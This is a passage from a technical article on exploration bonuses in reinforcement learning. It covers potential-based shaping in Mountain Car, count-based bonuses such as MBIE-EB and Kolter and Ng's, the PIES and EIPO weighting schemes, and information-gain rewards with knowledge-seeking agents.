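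Without a bonus, the agent explored by pulling levers at random. Its first 20 pulls were all random, and over the next 100 the share of random pulls fell steadily to 5%, where it stayed. By our calculation, the agent made about 72 random pulls in the first 120, enough to try roughly half of the levers. Reaching the last lever through random pulls alone would take around 9,000 more steps. Unlike the agent in the counterexample, which permanently stopped trying new levers after 60, an agent that keeps exploring this way never stops for good, but its potential can appear to have stopped changing for a long time.

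The entropy bonus depended on how varied the last ten pulls were. The appendix defines it as −10H, where H is the entropy of those pulls, but the figure's caption gives it the opposite sign. With a plus sign, an agent whose last ten pulls were all different earns 10 × log 10, about 23, at every pull, and an agent that keeps to one lever earns no bonus. The agent would have to give up this bonus to keep pulling the best lever, even after finding it. With a minus sign, an agent that tries another lever once lowers its reward by about 3.3 at each step until that pull drops out of the last ten, which discourages exploration. With either sign, the incentive stays equally strong throughout training. A count of levers tried, by contrast, stops distinguishing between levers once the agent has tried all 100.

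The experiment is only indirectly relevant to the theorem, because a single lifetime has no episode boundaries at which the agent could avoid a deduction. With discounting and a bounded potential, the result for whole lifetimes already applies, even if the potential is not monotone.

### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is an episodic task in which a car sits in a valley between two hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag on the right, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. In the standard version, each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. An agent that has never reached the flag has therefore received a return of −200 in every episode, whatever it did.

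Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, using ten seeds for each condition. They based the added rewards on displacement, the horizontal distance between the car and the lowest point of the valley:

- Direct displacement: the agent receives 4 times its current displacement at every step.
- State potential: the potential is 10 times the current displacement and is set to zero at the end of each episode.
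- Record potential: the potential is 10 times a smoothed record of the largest displacement so far. The record carries over to the next episode, with the correction for episodes that end early.

The record M follows the rule

Mₜ = 0.5 max(Mₜ₋₁, dₜ) + 0.5 Mₜ₋₁,

where dₜ is the current displacement. If the record is 0.4 and the car reaches 0.6, the record rises to 0.5, and a second step at 0.6 raises it to 0.55. With PPO's discount factor of 0.99, these two steps earn 10 × (0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.95 and 10 × (0.99 × 0.55 − 0.5) = 0.445. When the car rolls back down, the record stays at 0.55 and each step earns −0.055. Smoothing spreads the reward for a new record over several steps, and the record still never falls. It has a ceiling because the track has ends.

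Lidayan and colleagues report that the direct displacement reward preserves the best policy only at some weights. At a weight of 4, the reward exceeds the step penalty of 1 whenever the displacement is above 0.25. Suppose the car's average displacement is 0.4, so that it gains 0.6 per step. Swinging for 200 steps without finishing then has a discounted return of about 52, compared with about 42 for reaching the flag after 120 steps. The agent does better by staying in the valley, although this lowers its task return from −120 to −200. At a weight of 1, it would lose 0.6 per step, so it would do best to finish as soon as possible.

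The record potential preserves the best long-run policy at any weight, but a larger weight raises B, the total amount the potential can rise. At a weight of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent could sacrifice a hundred times as much task return in pursuit of new records before the potential settled.

The experiment also differs slightly from the theorem's setting. PPO ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel, each with its own record, so a record set in one copy didn't change the potential in the others. One policy could therefore earn a bonus for the same displacement in all 16. The total bonus is still bounded, but it can be up to 16 times as large.

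A settled potential can also affect training by adding a constant reward at every step. With a potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, this reward is −0.1 regardless of what the agent does. In theory, the constant makes no difference if episodes have equal lengths or the differences are corrected for. But Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to a potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

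### Converting curiosity

In Mountain Car, the quantity to record is obvious, but the prediction error behind curiosity bonuses such as ICM rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting such a bonus into two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for improvements in the agent's predictions.

The potential for unfamiliar states comes from a frozen novelty model f̂, which tries to reproduce fixed features f of a state, much as in RND:

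φ(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The model does not learn during an episode, so φ depends only on the current state, and the 1999 theorem applies. Even if the error is highest at the television, staying there does not add to the total.

The other potential is based on the accuracy of the agent's dynamics model, which predicts the next state, on a fixed set of test transitions. Accuracy is the average fall in prediction error on this set since the start of training. The potential is a smoothed record of the best accuracy so far, calculated by the same rule as the record in Mountain Car. It cannot fall, and the agent earns a bonus only when accuracy beats the record. The potential has a ceiling because the error cannot drop below zero.

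Using the record accuracy instead of the current accuracy matters when the test set includes a noisy television. If two test transitions start from the same picture and end in different ones, a model that always predicts the outcome it has observed most often can get at most one of them right, and which one may change as more random pictures come in. If one transition appears more often in the test set than the other, the current accuracy can rise and fall for as long as the agent watches, while the record rises to the highest value reached and stays there.

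If the novelty model and the test set never change, the bonus eventually stops guiding the agent. Lidayan and colleagues suggest updating both every few batches, for instance by adding the transitions that the dynamics model currently predicts worst. They require that the agent's choice of policy for an episode not affect the novelty model during that episode, and that the test set stay fixed long enough for the record to converge. But each new test set can allow the record to rise further. If the designer keeps replacing the set, the total bonus over training may have no limit, and the theorem covers only the periods between replacements. A set made of the worst predictions would also tend to fill with television pictures, and which ones would depend on the agent's own behaviour.

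### A television in a row of eight states

The appendix tests the conversion on eight states in a row, S0 to S7. The agent starts in S0, and the only task reward is at S7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching in S1 or S2 moves the agent to one of these two states at random, and watching in any other state does nothing. Episodes last eight steps, and the agent uses tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and occasional random actions.

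The dynamics model predicts the next state that has most often followed a given state and action. After one observation, it predicts any ordinary move correctly, but it is wrong about the television half the time. The curiosity bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual state, so watching the television gives an average bonus of η/4 per step, however much the agent has already watched. At η = 4, an agent that steps to S1 and watches for the remaining seven steps receives an expected discounted bonus of about 5.7 per episode.

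With η at 4 or more, the agents reliably settled on watching television. They earned almost no task return but a high composite return. At S3, they gave a higher value to going left, back towards the television, than to going right.

For the converted bonus, the researchers set the novelty model's error by hand to 0 in S0, 1 in S1 to S3 and 3 in S4 to S7. The test set contained transitions from S1 to S5, including several from the television. The researchers multiplied the accuracy record by 5 to match the scale of the task reward. Over 20 runs per condition, the agents with the converted bonus learned to reach S7 sooner than those without a bonus, and they did not end up watching television. Each of the two potentials also helped when used alone. The agents' value estimate for going right from S3 rose long before they received any task reward.

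The removal of the television trap is the more convincing result, because the original bonus reliably produced the trap in the same environment. The gain in speed comes partly from the hand-set novelty model, which gave high potentials to the half of the row that contained the reward. The description also does not mention setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode, as a potential on states requires. If the researchers left it in place, an episode that ended in S4 to S7 earned about 1.3 more than one that ended at the television (0.95⁸ × (3 − 1)). In this environment, that would have pushed the agent towards the goal. If the television had been at the far end of the row and the reward near the start, the leftover potential would have pushed the agent away from the reward.

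## Bonuses that fade with visits or on a schedule

A bounded potential that never decreases limits the total bonus an agent can collect. Another approach is to shrink the bonus, either as the agent revisits the same places or as the designer lowers the bonus's weight during training. The total may still grow without limit, and how much harm that can do depends on how fast the bonus shrinks.

### Two rates for counting visits

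In 2008, Strehl and Littman published MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus), an algorithm that keeps a table of average rewards and transition frequencies and plans with it. As *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) sets out, it computes the value of each state from

V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + β/√n(s, a)],

where R̂ is the average reward so far, E averages over the next states s′ in the table, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s.

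*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the square root to Chernoff bounds, which limit how far the average of random samples is likely to be from the true mean. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A bound of this kind then gives the size of β:

β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m is a constant of the algorithm. With this β, the estimate for one action after n samples is wrong by more than β/√n with probability at most δ/(|S||A|m). Over all states, all actions and m different values of n, these probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the agent never underestimates an action.

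Such an agent either does about as well as it expects, and so about as well as possible, or it reaches an action it has rarely tried. When it reaches a rarely tried action, it learns something and that action's bonus shrinks, which can happen only a limited number of times. This gives a guarantee called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best on all but T steps, where T is polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

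The guarantee covers the agent's task performance during learning, which no theorem about optimality-preserving rewards does. But T is large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which is 75 billion steps for a corridor of five squares and three actions with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The bonus is also much larger than designers normally use. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 25.8, although no policy in this corridor can have a value above 10.

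A year later, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng proposed a bonus of β/(1 + n), which shrinks much faster. Here n includes imaginary observations that represent the agent's prior. They proved that after a polynomial number of steps, the agent performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy with high probability. This guarantee compares the agent with an ideal learner that has the same prior, not with the best policy for its actual environment.

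An estimate's typical error shrinks as 1/√n, while the most that one more observation can change the estimate shrinks as 1/n. After 99 tosses of a fair coin, for example, an agent's estimate of the probability of heads is typically off by about 0.05, and one more toss can move it by at most 0.01. To guarantee that it finds the best policy in every MDP, MBIE-EB has to allow for the whole error. A Bayesian learner considers only what the next observations could change, so it may reasonably stop exploring while its estimate is still wrong, as the caterpillar with a discount factor of 0.8 did when it never tried the bush.

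Kolter and Ng also showed that this difference is unavoidable. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that their theorem covers any bonus that stays below β/nᵖ for some p greater than 1/2. For every such bonus, there is an MDP in which the agent keeps falling short of the best policy by more than a fixed amount, with probability above 0.15. *Curious Explorer* (2021) adds that exact Bayesian methods cannot be PAC-MDP either.

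A choice between two levers shows why. The agent knows that one lever always pays 0.495. The other pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it is worth 0.5, but the agent has to learn that from experience. If the bonus for the uncertain lever is 10/n after n pulls, it is down to 0.00625 after 1,600 pulls, when the lever's average payout has a standard deviation of 0.0125. In about 16% of cases the average is below 0.4875, so the average plus the bonus is less than 0.494. The agent then switches to the known lever, if it has not already, and never improves its estimate of the uncertain one. From then on it loses 0.005 per pull on average. A bonus of 10/√n would still be 0.25 after 1,600 pulls. Raising the 10/n bonus to 100/n does not solve the problem, because the same thing happens when the known lever pays 0.4995.

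These are worst cases. In the Chain problem, a standard small test, Kolter and Ng's algorithm found the best policy with fewer samples than a PAC-MDP algorithm.

### A vanishing payment and a finite total

The bonus for each visit can shrink toward zero while the total keeps growing. The table lists the bonuses for repeated visits to one square, with β = 1.

| Bonus at visit n | Payment at visit 10,000 | Total after 100 visits | Total after 10,000 | Total after 1,000,000 |
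|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.01 | 18.6 | 198.5 | 1,998.5 |
| 1/n | 0.0001 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| 1/n² | 0.00000001 | 1.635 | 1.645 | 1.645 |

The first two totals have no limit, while the third never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. The third total's limit also bounds how much task return an agent gives up if it maximises the undiscounted composite return over its whole training. Because no bonus is negative, such an agent departs from the best policy for the task only if its bonuses at least make up for the task return it loses. In a corridor of five squares, a bonus of 1/n² can therefore reduce the task return by at most 5 × 1.645, about 8.2, however long training lasts.

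With a bonus of 1/√n, the bonuses over T steps in five squares add up to at most 2√(5T). This bound is about 4,470 after a million steps, or 0.0045 per step. The total loss may grow forever while the average loss per step goes to zero.

No bonus that is a power of the visit count n provides both the PAC-MDP guarantee and a finite total. The guarantee requires a bonus that shrinks no faster than 1/√n, and the total is finite only if the bonus shrinks faster than 1/n. Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks too fast for the guarantee and too slowly for a finite total. These results also assume a fixed, finite set of squares. If the agent can keep finding new squares, each one starts at the full bonus.

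### Counts that start again every episode

Many programs reset the counts at the start of each episode. The bonus still fades within an episode, but a square's first visit earns as much in the millionth episode as in the first. The total bonus over training therefore has no limit, even if the bonus is 1/n².

Forbes and colleagues used a count of this kind in DoorKey-8x8. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has been on a given tile during the episode, counted separately with and without the key. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Turning left and then right leaves the agent where it started, but each of the two steps raises the tile's count and earns a bonus.

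Waiting delays the goal reward, which costs 1 − γᵗ for a wait of t steps. If the agent has been on its tile n times, including the present step, waiting is better than going on when

1 − γᵗ < Σ α γᵏ/(n + k + 1), summed over k from 0 to t − 1.

With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, one wasted step loses the agent 0.005 and earns it a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1). The bonus is 0.0125 when n is 1, 0.0083 when n is 2 and 0.00625 when n is 3, so wasting a step gives a net gain at each of the first three visits to a tile. At n = 4 the bonus is exactly 0.005 and the net gain is zero. On a new tile, waiting three steps gives the largest net gain, but any wait of up to ten steps still beats moving on at once.

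The inequality is exact only when the goal is the next thing the agent would collect. When the goal is further away, discounting reduces the loss from delaying it, but waiting also delays the bonuses on later tiles.

Forbes and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps with this setting. The agent without a bonus almost never reached the goal and used nearly all of the 640 steps allowed. The agent with the bonus learned the task but took 62 steps on average, while the best agents whose bonuses were later taken back took about 36. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting is never worthwhile, because a wasted step loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025. In that setting, the agent with the plain bonus took 37.3 steps on average and the agent without it took 35.9. The sizes of both gaps are consistent with the inequality, although the experiment did not separately measure how often agents waited.

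### Episodic bonuses and memory

A bonus that never fades can also help throughout training, depending on the task and on what the agent can remember. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents with five kinds of memory network, and one kind of network without memory, in three environments. They gave each agent either no bonus or one of two episodic bonuses, and ran ten seeds for every combination.

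The E3B bonus is φᵀC⁻¹φ, where φ is a vector of features of the current observation and C is the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier steps of the episode, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. If each position had its own feature, equal to 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, the bonus would be 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits to the current position in the episode. This is nearly Kolter and Ng's bonus with the counts reset after every episode. NovelD rewards a rise in RND novelty from one state to the next, but only on the first visit to the new state in an episode.

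In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further next time. Without a bonus, the agents with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. E3B raised the success rate from 16% to 56% for the RetNet network and from 17% to 63% for the GatedDeltaNet network, but only from 14% to 18% for a GRU, an older and widely used design. With E3B, the success rate of the agent without memory fell from 6% to almost zero.

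The bonus had a different effect in MemoryS13, where the agent must look at an object near the start and later choose the matching branch of a junction. With a narrow field of view, GRU and RetNet agents did no better than chance without a bonus, and E3B raised both success rates above 90%. In a third task, the agent received ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse. Exploring could not reveal anything, and neither bonus changed any success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

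Malegaonkar and colleagues also varied the task reward in MysteryPath. The penalty version subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path, the distractor version gave a tiny reward for returning to known tiles, and the aligned version gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

| Memory | Bonus | Success reward only | Penalty | Distractor | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
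| GRU | E3B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | None | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| RetNet | E3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | None | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| GatedDeltaNet | E3B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Neither the penalty nor the distractor changes the best policy, but agents without a bonus failed to learn when either was present. With the penalty, they stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. E3B enabled the agents to learn in both cases, but it lowered success under the aligned reward for four of the five memory networks. With E3B, an agent's success rate was nearly the same whichever task reward it received, so the bonus seems to have influenced these agents more than the differences between the task rewards did.

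The stalling condition suggests one reason. E3B's bonus was about 2.6 times the penalty, or 0.020 per step, while delaying a reward of 1 by one step reduces its discounted value by only 0.005 at the study's discount factor of 0.995. NovelD's bonus was about 0.3 times the penalty, or 0.0023 per step, and it did much less harm under the aligned reward, where it even raised GatedDeltaNet to 0.82. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the harm to E3B giving a bonus at every step, which interferes with a task reward that is already frequent. They did not test whether the bonus had changed the best policy or only made it harder to learn, and they used a single learning algorithm.

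### What learning needs when the bonus changes

Even a harmless bonus can keep an agent's value estimates from converging if the bonus never stops changing. Tabular Q-learning converges if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that later updates can correct any early error, and a finite sum of squares, so that random noise averages out. A step size of 1/k at the k-th update meets both requirements. If the reward includes a changing bonus, the bonus must also converge to a fixed average for each state and action.

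Suppose an agent estimates the bonus for one lever with step sizes of 1/k, so its estimate is the average of all bonuses so far. The bonus is 0 for the first pull, 1 for the next two, 0 for the next four, 1 for the next eight, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the last. The average then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. If another lever is worth 0.5, the agent keeps switching which lever it ranks higher, even though the rewards are bounded and the step sizes are correct.

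An agent's own behaviour can produce such swings. Suppose an agent receives a prediction-error bonus in two rooms, and the predictor gradually becomes less accurate about any room the agent leaves. While the agent stays in the first room, the bonus there falls and the bonus in the second rises. Once the difference is large enough, the agent moves, and the process reverses. Forbes and colleagues gave this kind of instability as the reason the conversion of arbitrary rewards cannot handle most exploration bonuses.

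For the agent to end up with the best policy for the task, the bonus must converge to something harmless, such as zero. The prediction error at the noisy screen also converges, but to 0.875, and an agent can learn accurate values for that reward and keep watching.

How small the bonus must be depends on the discount factor. If every bonus lies between 0 and M, bonuses raise each Q-value by at most M/(1 − γ), so the best action stays best if it leads the alternatives by more than that. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 0.1, M must be below 0.001. A bonus of 1/√n falls to that level after a million visits, and a bonus of 1/n after a thousand. The least-visited action must reach these counts, because its bonus is the largest.

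Bonuses can also stay in the estimates after they stop. Suppose a lever gives a bonus of 1 for its first 10,000 pulls and nothing afterwards. With step sizes of 1/k, the bonus still adds 0.5 to the estimate after 20,000 pulls and 0.1 after 100,000. A constant step size of 0.1 would remove the bonus within about 50 pulls, but the estimate would keep fluctuating with noise in the other rewards.

### PIES: a weight that falls to zero

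PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping) is the method Behboudian and colleagues proposed to replace that conversion. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward alone and keeps the conversion's second table Φ, which learns the negative of the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − wΦ(s, a).

The weight w starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent compares only task values, and any convergence guarantee its learning algorithm has for the original task applies again. The agent cannot slow the schedule by doing badly or by finding more of the expert's rewards. It can only spend more steps at the current weight by making an episode longer.

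In the four-square grid with the bad expert, going straight to the goal from the neighbouring square is worth 1. Stepping away first is worth at most 0.3² = 0.09 in task reward, but 1.10 in advice if the agent keeps alternating. Once both tables are accurate, the agent prefers the goal when 0.09 + 1.10w < 1, that is, when w is below about 0.83. With C = 5, w falls below this threshold in the second episode, and with C = 50, in the tenth.

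In Behboudian and colleagues' experiments, agents with PIES found the best policy despite the bad expert's advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without advice, slightly in the small grid and more clearly in the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task. But the researchers tried several values of C and kept the best for each kind of advice. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose C this way.

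The guarantee also requires enough training and exploration after the weight reaches zero. The schedule removes the bonus even if the agent still needs it to find any task reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same schedule directly to the weight on an RND bonus, and the agent's scores in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge dropped as the weight approached zero.

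### EIPO: a weight that depends on task performance

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the bonus's weight according to the agent's results. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), looks for the policy with the highest composite return among those that earn as much task reward as the best task policy. An exact solution would always be optimal for the task, and the bonus would only affect which of the equally good policies was chosen.

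A Lagrange multiplier λ builds the constraint into the training objective by setting the penalty for violating it. The agent trains a mixed policy to maximise the discounted sum of (1 + λ)R + F, where R is the task reward and F the bonus, so a larger λ makes the bonus matter less. It also trains a task policy on the task reward alone. λ rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy and falls when it earns more.

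In the corridor with a fixed bonus of 1 for square 1, the policy that watched the screen until the last moment had a task return of 8 and received 15 in bonuses, compared with 9.8 and no bonus for walking straight out. Watching scores higher as long as 8(1 + λ) + 15 is more than 9.8(1 + λ), or until λ reaches about 7.3. The shortfall in task return is 1.8, so if each update adds a tenth of that to λ, the agent stops watching after about 41 updates.

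This calculation assumes that the task policy has already found the exit. The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO compares the mixed policy with the current task policy. If neither policy has found the exit, they may earn the same task return, in which case λ stays the same no matter how long the agent spends at the screen. Chen and colleagues also estimate each policy's return from the other's experience, which works only while the two behave similarly. The two policies share part of a neural network.

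EIPO therefore lacks the guarantee that PIES has. Forbes, Wang and colleagues point out that no theorem shows EIPO leaves the set of best policies unchanged. PIES ends the influence of the advice at a time the designer chooses, whether or not the agent still needs it, while EIPO can keep the bonus, or increase its weight again, for as long as the bonus does not seem to reduce task reward. The agent's behaviour therefore affects the weight under EIPO but not under PIES.

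### How EIPO performed

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a task reward at the top and a corridor along the bottom, where red dots appeared at random places each episode. The dots distracted an agent with an RND bonus, which did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did better than both over five seeds. Its λ fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the task reward, and rose after about a million steps, when the task reward was worth exploiting.

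They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game and method. Their main measure is the probability that a run with one method outscores a run with another. This probability was 0.49 for RND against no bonus (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the standard bonus made no consistent difference across these games. It was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus (0.62 to 0.67).

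EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outperforming an RND bonus whose weight fell on a fixed linear schedule. In most games λ rose during training, much as it would under such a schedule, but in some it fell. In Carnival, a late fall in λ coincided with a jump in the score. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also did better than RND with a weight tuned separately for each game. This suggests that part of EIPO's advantage comes from changing the weight during training.

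The evidence that EIPO helps is weaker for hard exploration. On the games where RND beats having no bonus, EIPO's average normalised score was 436 (confidence interval 109 to 875) and plain RND's was 385 (86 to 757), so the intervals overlapped heavily. EIPO may have avoided harm in the easy games without exploring any better in the hard ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM and kept the same initial λ and step size, the gains were less consistent. They could not tell whether ICM is a worse bonus or EIPO's settings need tuning for each bonus.

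## Information rewards with a limited total

The bonuses in the previous section fade at a rate the designer chooses, whether or not the agent still has something to learn. A bonus for information gain instead fades because the agent becomes less uncertain. The agent's initial uncertainty limits the total bonus that any policy can collect.

### Entropy and information gain

Suppose an agent does not know which of several worlds it is in, and its belief b gives world M the probability b(M). The entropy of the belief is

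H(b) = −Σ b(M) log₂ b(M),

summed over the worlds and measured in bits. If K worlds are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ K, so four equally likely worlds give 2 bits. An agent that is certain has an entropy of 0, which is the lowest possible value.

Information gain, the fall in entropy H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁), can be negative. If the agent gives one world a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and new evidence brings both to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But the expected gain, averaged over everything the agent thinks it might observe, is never negative, because it equals the mutual information between the world and the observation.

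*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) measures the gain as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old one, Σ bₜ₊₁(M) log₂(bₜ₊₁(M)/bₜ(M)). This is never negative, even for a single observation. In the example it is 0.74 bits because the belief changed a lot, even though the agent became less certain. Both measures have the same expected value before each observation, but they can give different totals over a run.

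### Why no policy can exceed the limit

If a program pays the fall in entropy at every step, the payments over T steps add up to

(H(b₀) − H(b₁)) + (H(b₁) − H(b₂)) + … + (H(b_{T−1}) − H(b_T)) = H(b₀) − H(b_T) ≤ H(b₀).

The entropies in between cancel, and the last one cannot be below zero, so the information rewards add up to at most H(b₀) in every run, for every policy and any T. The agent controls each reward and how much of the total it collects by choosing what to look at, but it cannot exceed this limit. The corresponding history potential is −H(b), which is at most zero.

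With the KL measure, the limit holds only on average. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected KL gain over a long stretch equals the gain over its first part plus the expected gain over the rest. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the average of the agent's possible future beliefs equals its present belief. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, show that the expected total gain over an endless sequence, averaged over the agent's own prior, is at most H(b₀). Their sequences involve no actions, but any fixed policy turns an environment into such a sequence.

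For example, a prize is in one of four boxes, all equally likely, and the agent opens them one at a time. With probability 1/4 the first box contains the prize, and the agent gains all 2 bits. Otherwise three boxes remain and it gains 2 − log₂ 3, about 0.42 bits. The expected gain from the first box is 0.81 bits. The second box adds 0.69 on average and the third 0.5, for a total of 2. An agent that could ask which pair of boxes holds the prize, and then which box of the pair, would gain 1 bit from each answer, also for a total of 2.

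A coin that the agent knows to be fair sits next to the boxes. A surprise bonus of −log₂ p gives 1 bit for every toss, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses, but the information gain from each toss is zero. Heads has the same probability in all four worlds, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change the agent's belief.

A limited total can still change which policy is best. If the screen in the corridor shows one of four pictures and never changes, seeing it for the first time earns 2 bits, while the detour lowers task return by 0.4. At a weight of 1 per bit, the agent makes the detour once and walks straight to the exit in later runs. An agent that maximises its undiscounted composite return over all of training loses, on average, at most the weight times H(b₀) in task return, which is 2 here. If the program resets the belief after each run, the agent makes the detour every time.

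### Payments that can exceed the limit

Sun and colleagues give an example in which an agent learns the probabilities of three possible outcomes from 1,000 random draws. The sum of the one-step KL gains kept rising, while the KL divergence between the latest belief and the initial one went up and down, and the gap between the two measures became large. When a belief moves away and then comes back, the agent earns KL gains in both directions.

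A program might instead reward the expected gain before each observation. The total reward stays within the limit when averaged over the agent's prior, but it can exceed the limit in the world the agent is actually in. Lattimore and colleagues bound the expected total in world M by H(b₀)/b₀(M). For some sets of K equally likely worlds, the expected total in one of them is more than ½(ln K)² − 1 nats. With 1,000 worlds, this lower bound is 22.9 nats, compared with an initial entropy of 6.9. Rewarding the actual fall in entropy avoids both problems.

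### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the payments for falls in entropy add up to

Σ γᵗ(H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)) = H(b₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗH(bₜ₊₁).

The total still cannot exceed H(b₀), but it now depends on when the agent learns. At γ = 0.9, learning 2 bits immediately is worth 2, learning 1 bit in each of the first two steps is worth 1.9, and learning both bits ten steps later is worth 0.70. An agent would therefore choose 1 bit now over 2 bits ten steps later, even if the 2 bits included everything it could learn now.

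Rewarding the agent with H(bₜ) − γH(bₜ₊₁) instead would remove this incentive, because that reward has the potential-based form, with −H(b) as the potential. The discounted total is then H(b₀) for every policy. An agent that never opens a box receives 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also 2.

### Unlimited uncertainty and approximate beliefs

The limit is useful only if H(b₀) is finite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, for which the expected gain from T tosses grows with log T. By our calculation, it is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. Discounting makes this total finite, but they describe a growing list of levers, each with more possible outcomes than the last, for which even the discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the information in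 the environment, or the rate at which it grows, must be bounded.

Exact beliefs are practical only for small sets of possible worlds. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, programs usually estimate information gain with Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks, which require a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images. Such approximations can also remove the limit on total reward, because a network can forget what it learned and earn reward for learning it again.

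Suppose that learning about either of two rooms makes a network forget 1 bit about the other. If the program rewards learning but does not penalize forgetting, an agent that walks back and forth receives 1 bit of reward per trip forever. The KL measure has this flaw, and so does any bonus that replaces negative gains with zero. If the program also penalizes rises in entropy, the sum still telescopes, and the total is limited as long as the entropy estimate has a lowest value. Beliefs about continuous quantities have no lowest entropy unless the program sets one. Even then, the limit applies to the network's certainty, which can be high when its beliefs are wrong.

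### Knowledge-seeking agents

Some theorists have studied agents that have no task reward and only try to learn. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed one based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and gives simpler ones more weight. Let ξ(e) be the probability that this weighted mixture of worlds assigns to an observation e. The early knowledge-seeking agents received a reward of −ξ(e) or −log ξ(e), so they preferred observations they considered unlikely.

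This works if every possible world is deterministic, because an unlikely observation then always rules out some worlds. Finding the prize in the first of the four boxes has a surprise of 2 bits and an information gain of 2 bits. In general, the expected surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = Σ b(M) KL(M‖ξ) + Σ b(M) H(M).

Here KL(M‖ξ) measures how much world M's prediction for the next observation differs from the mixture's, and H(M) is the entropy of that observation in world M. The sum containing KL(M‖ξ) is the expected information gain, and the sum containing H(M) is noise. A deterministic world has no noise. Once the agent knows how the random screen in the corridor works, all the surprise there is noise.

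In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this with an agent called KL-KSA, which is rewarded only for information. It may watch the screen at first, because some of the worlds it considers predict a pattern in the pictures. As these predictions fail, the remaining worlds assign the same probabilities to the pictures, KL(M‖ξ) falls to zero, and the screen no longer yields reward.

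Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. They tested it only on toy problems. When the agent considers every computable world, no computer can run it exactly.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes BayesExp, which combines this reward with a task. The agent normally pursues the task reward. When the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the knowledge-seeking policy for a while and then returns to the task. The limit on total information also limits the expected number of these interruptions. If the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and each interruption has an expected undiscounted gain of at least 0.1 bits, there can be at most 20 on average. BayesExp lowers the threshold towards zero so that the agent never permanently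 stops exploring.

### Comparing policies by the evidence they collect

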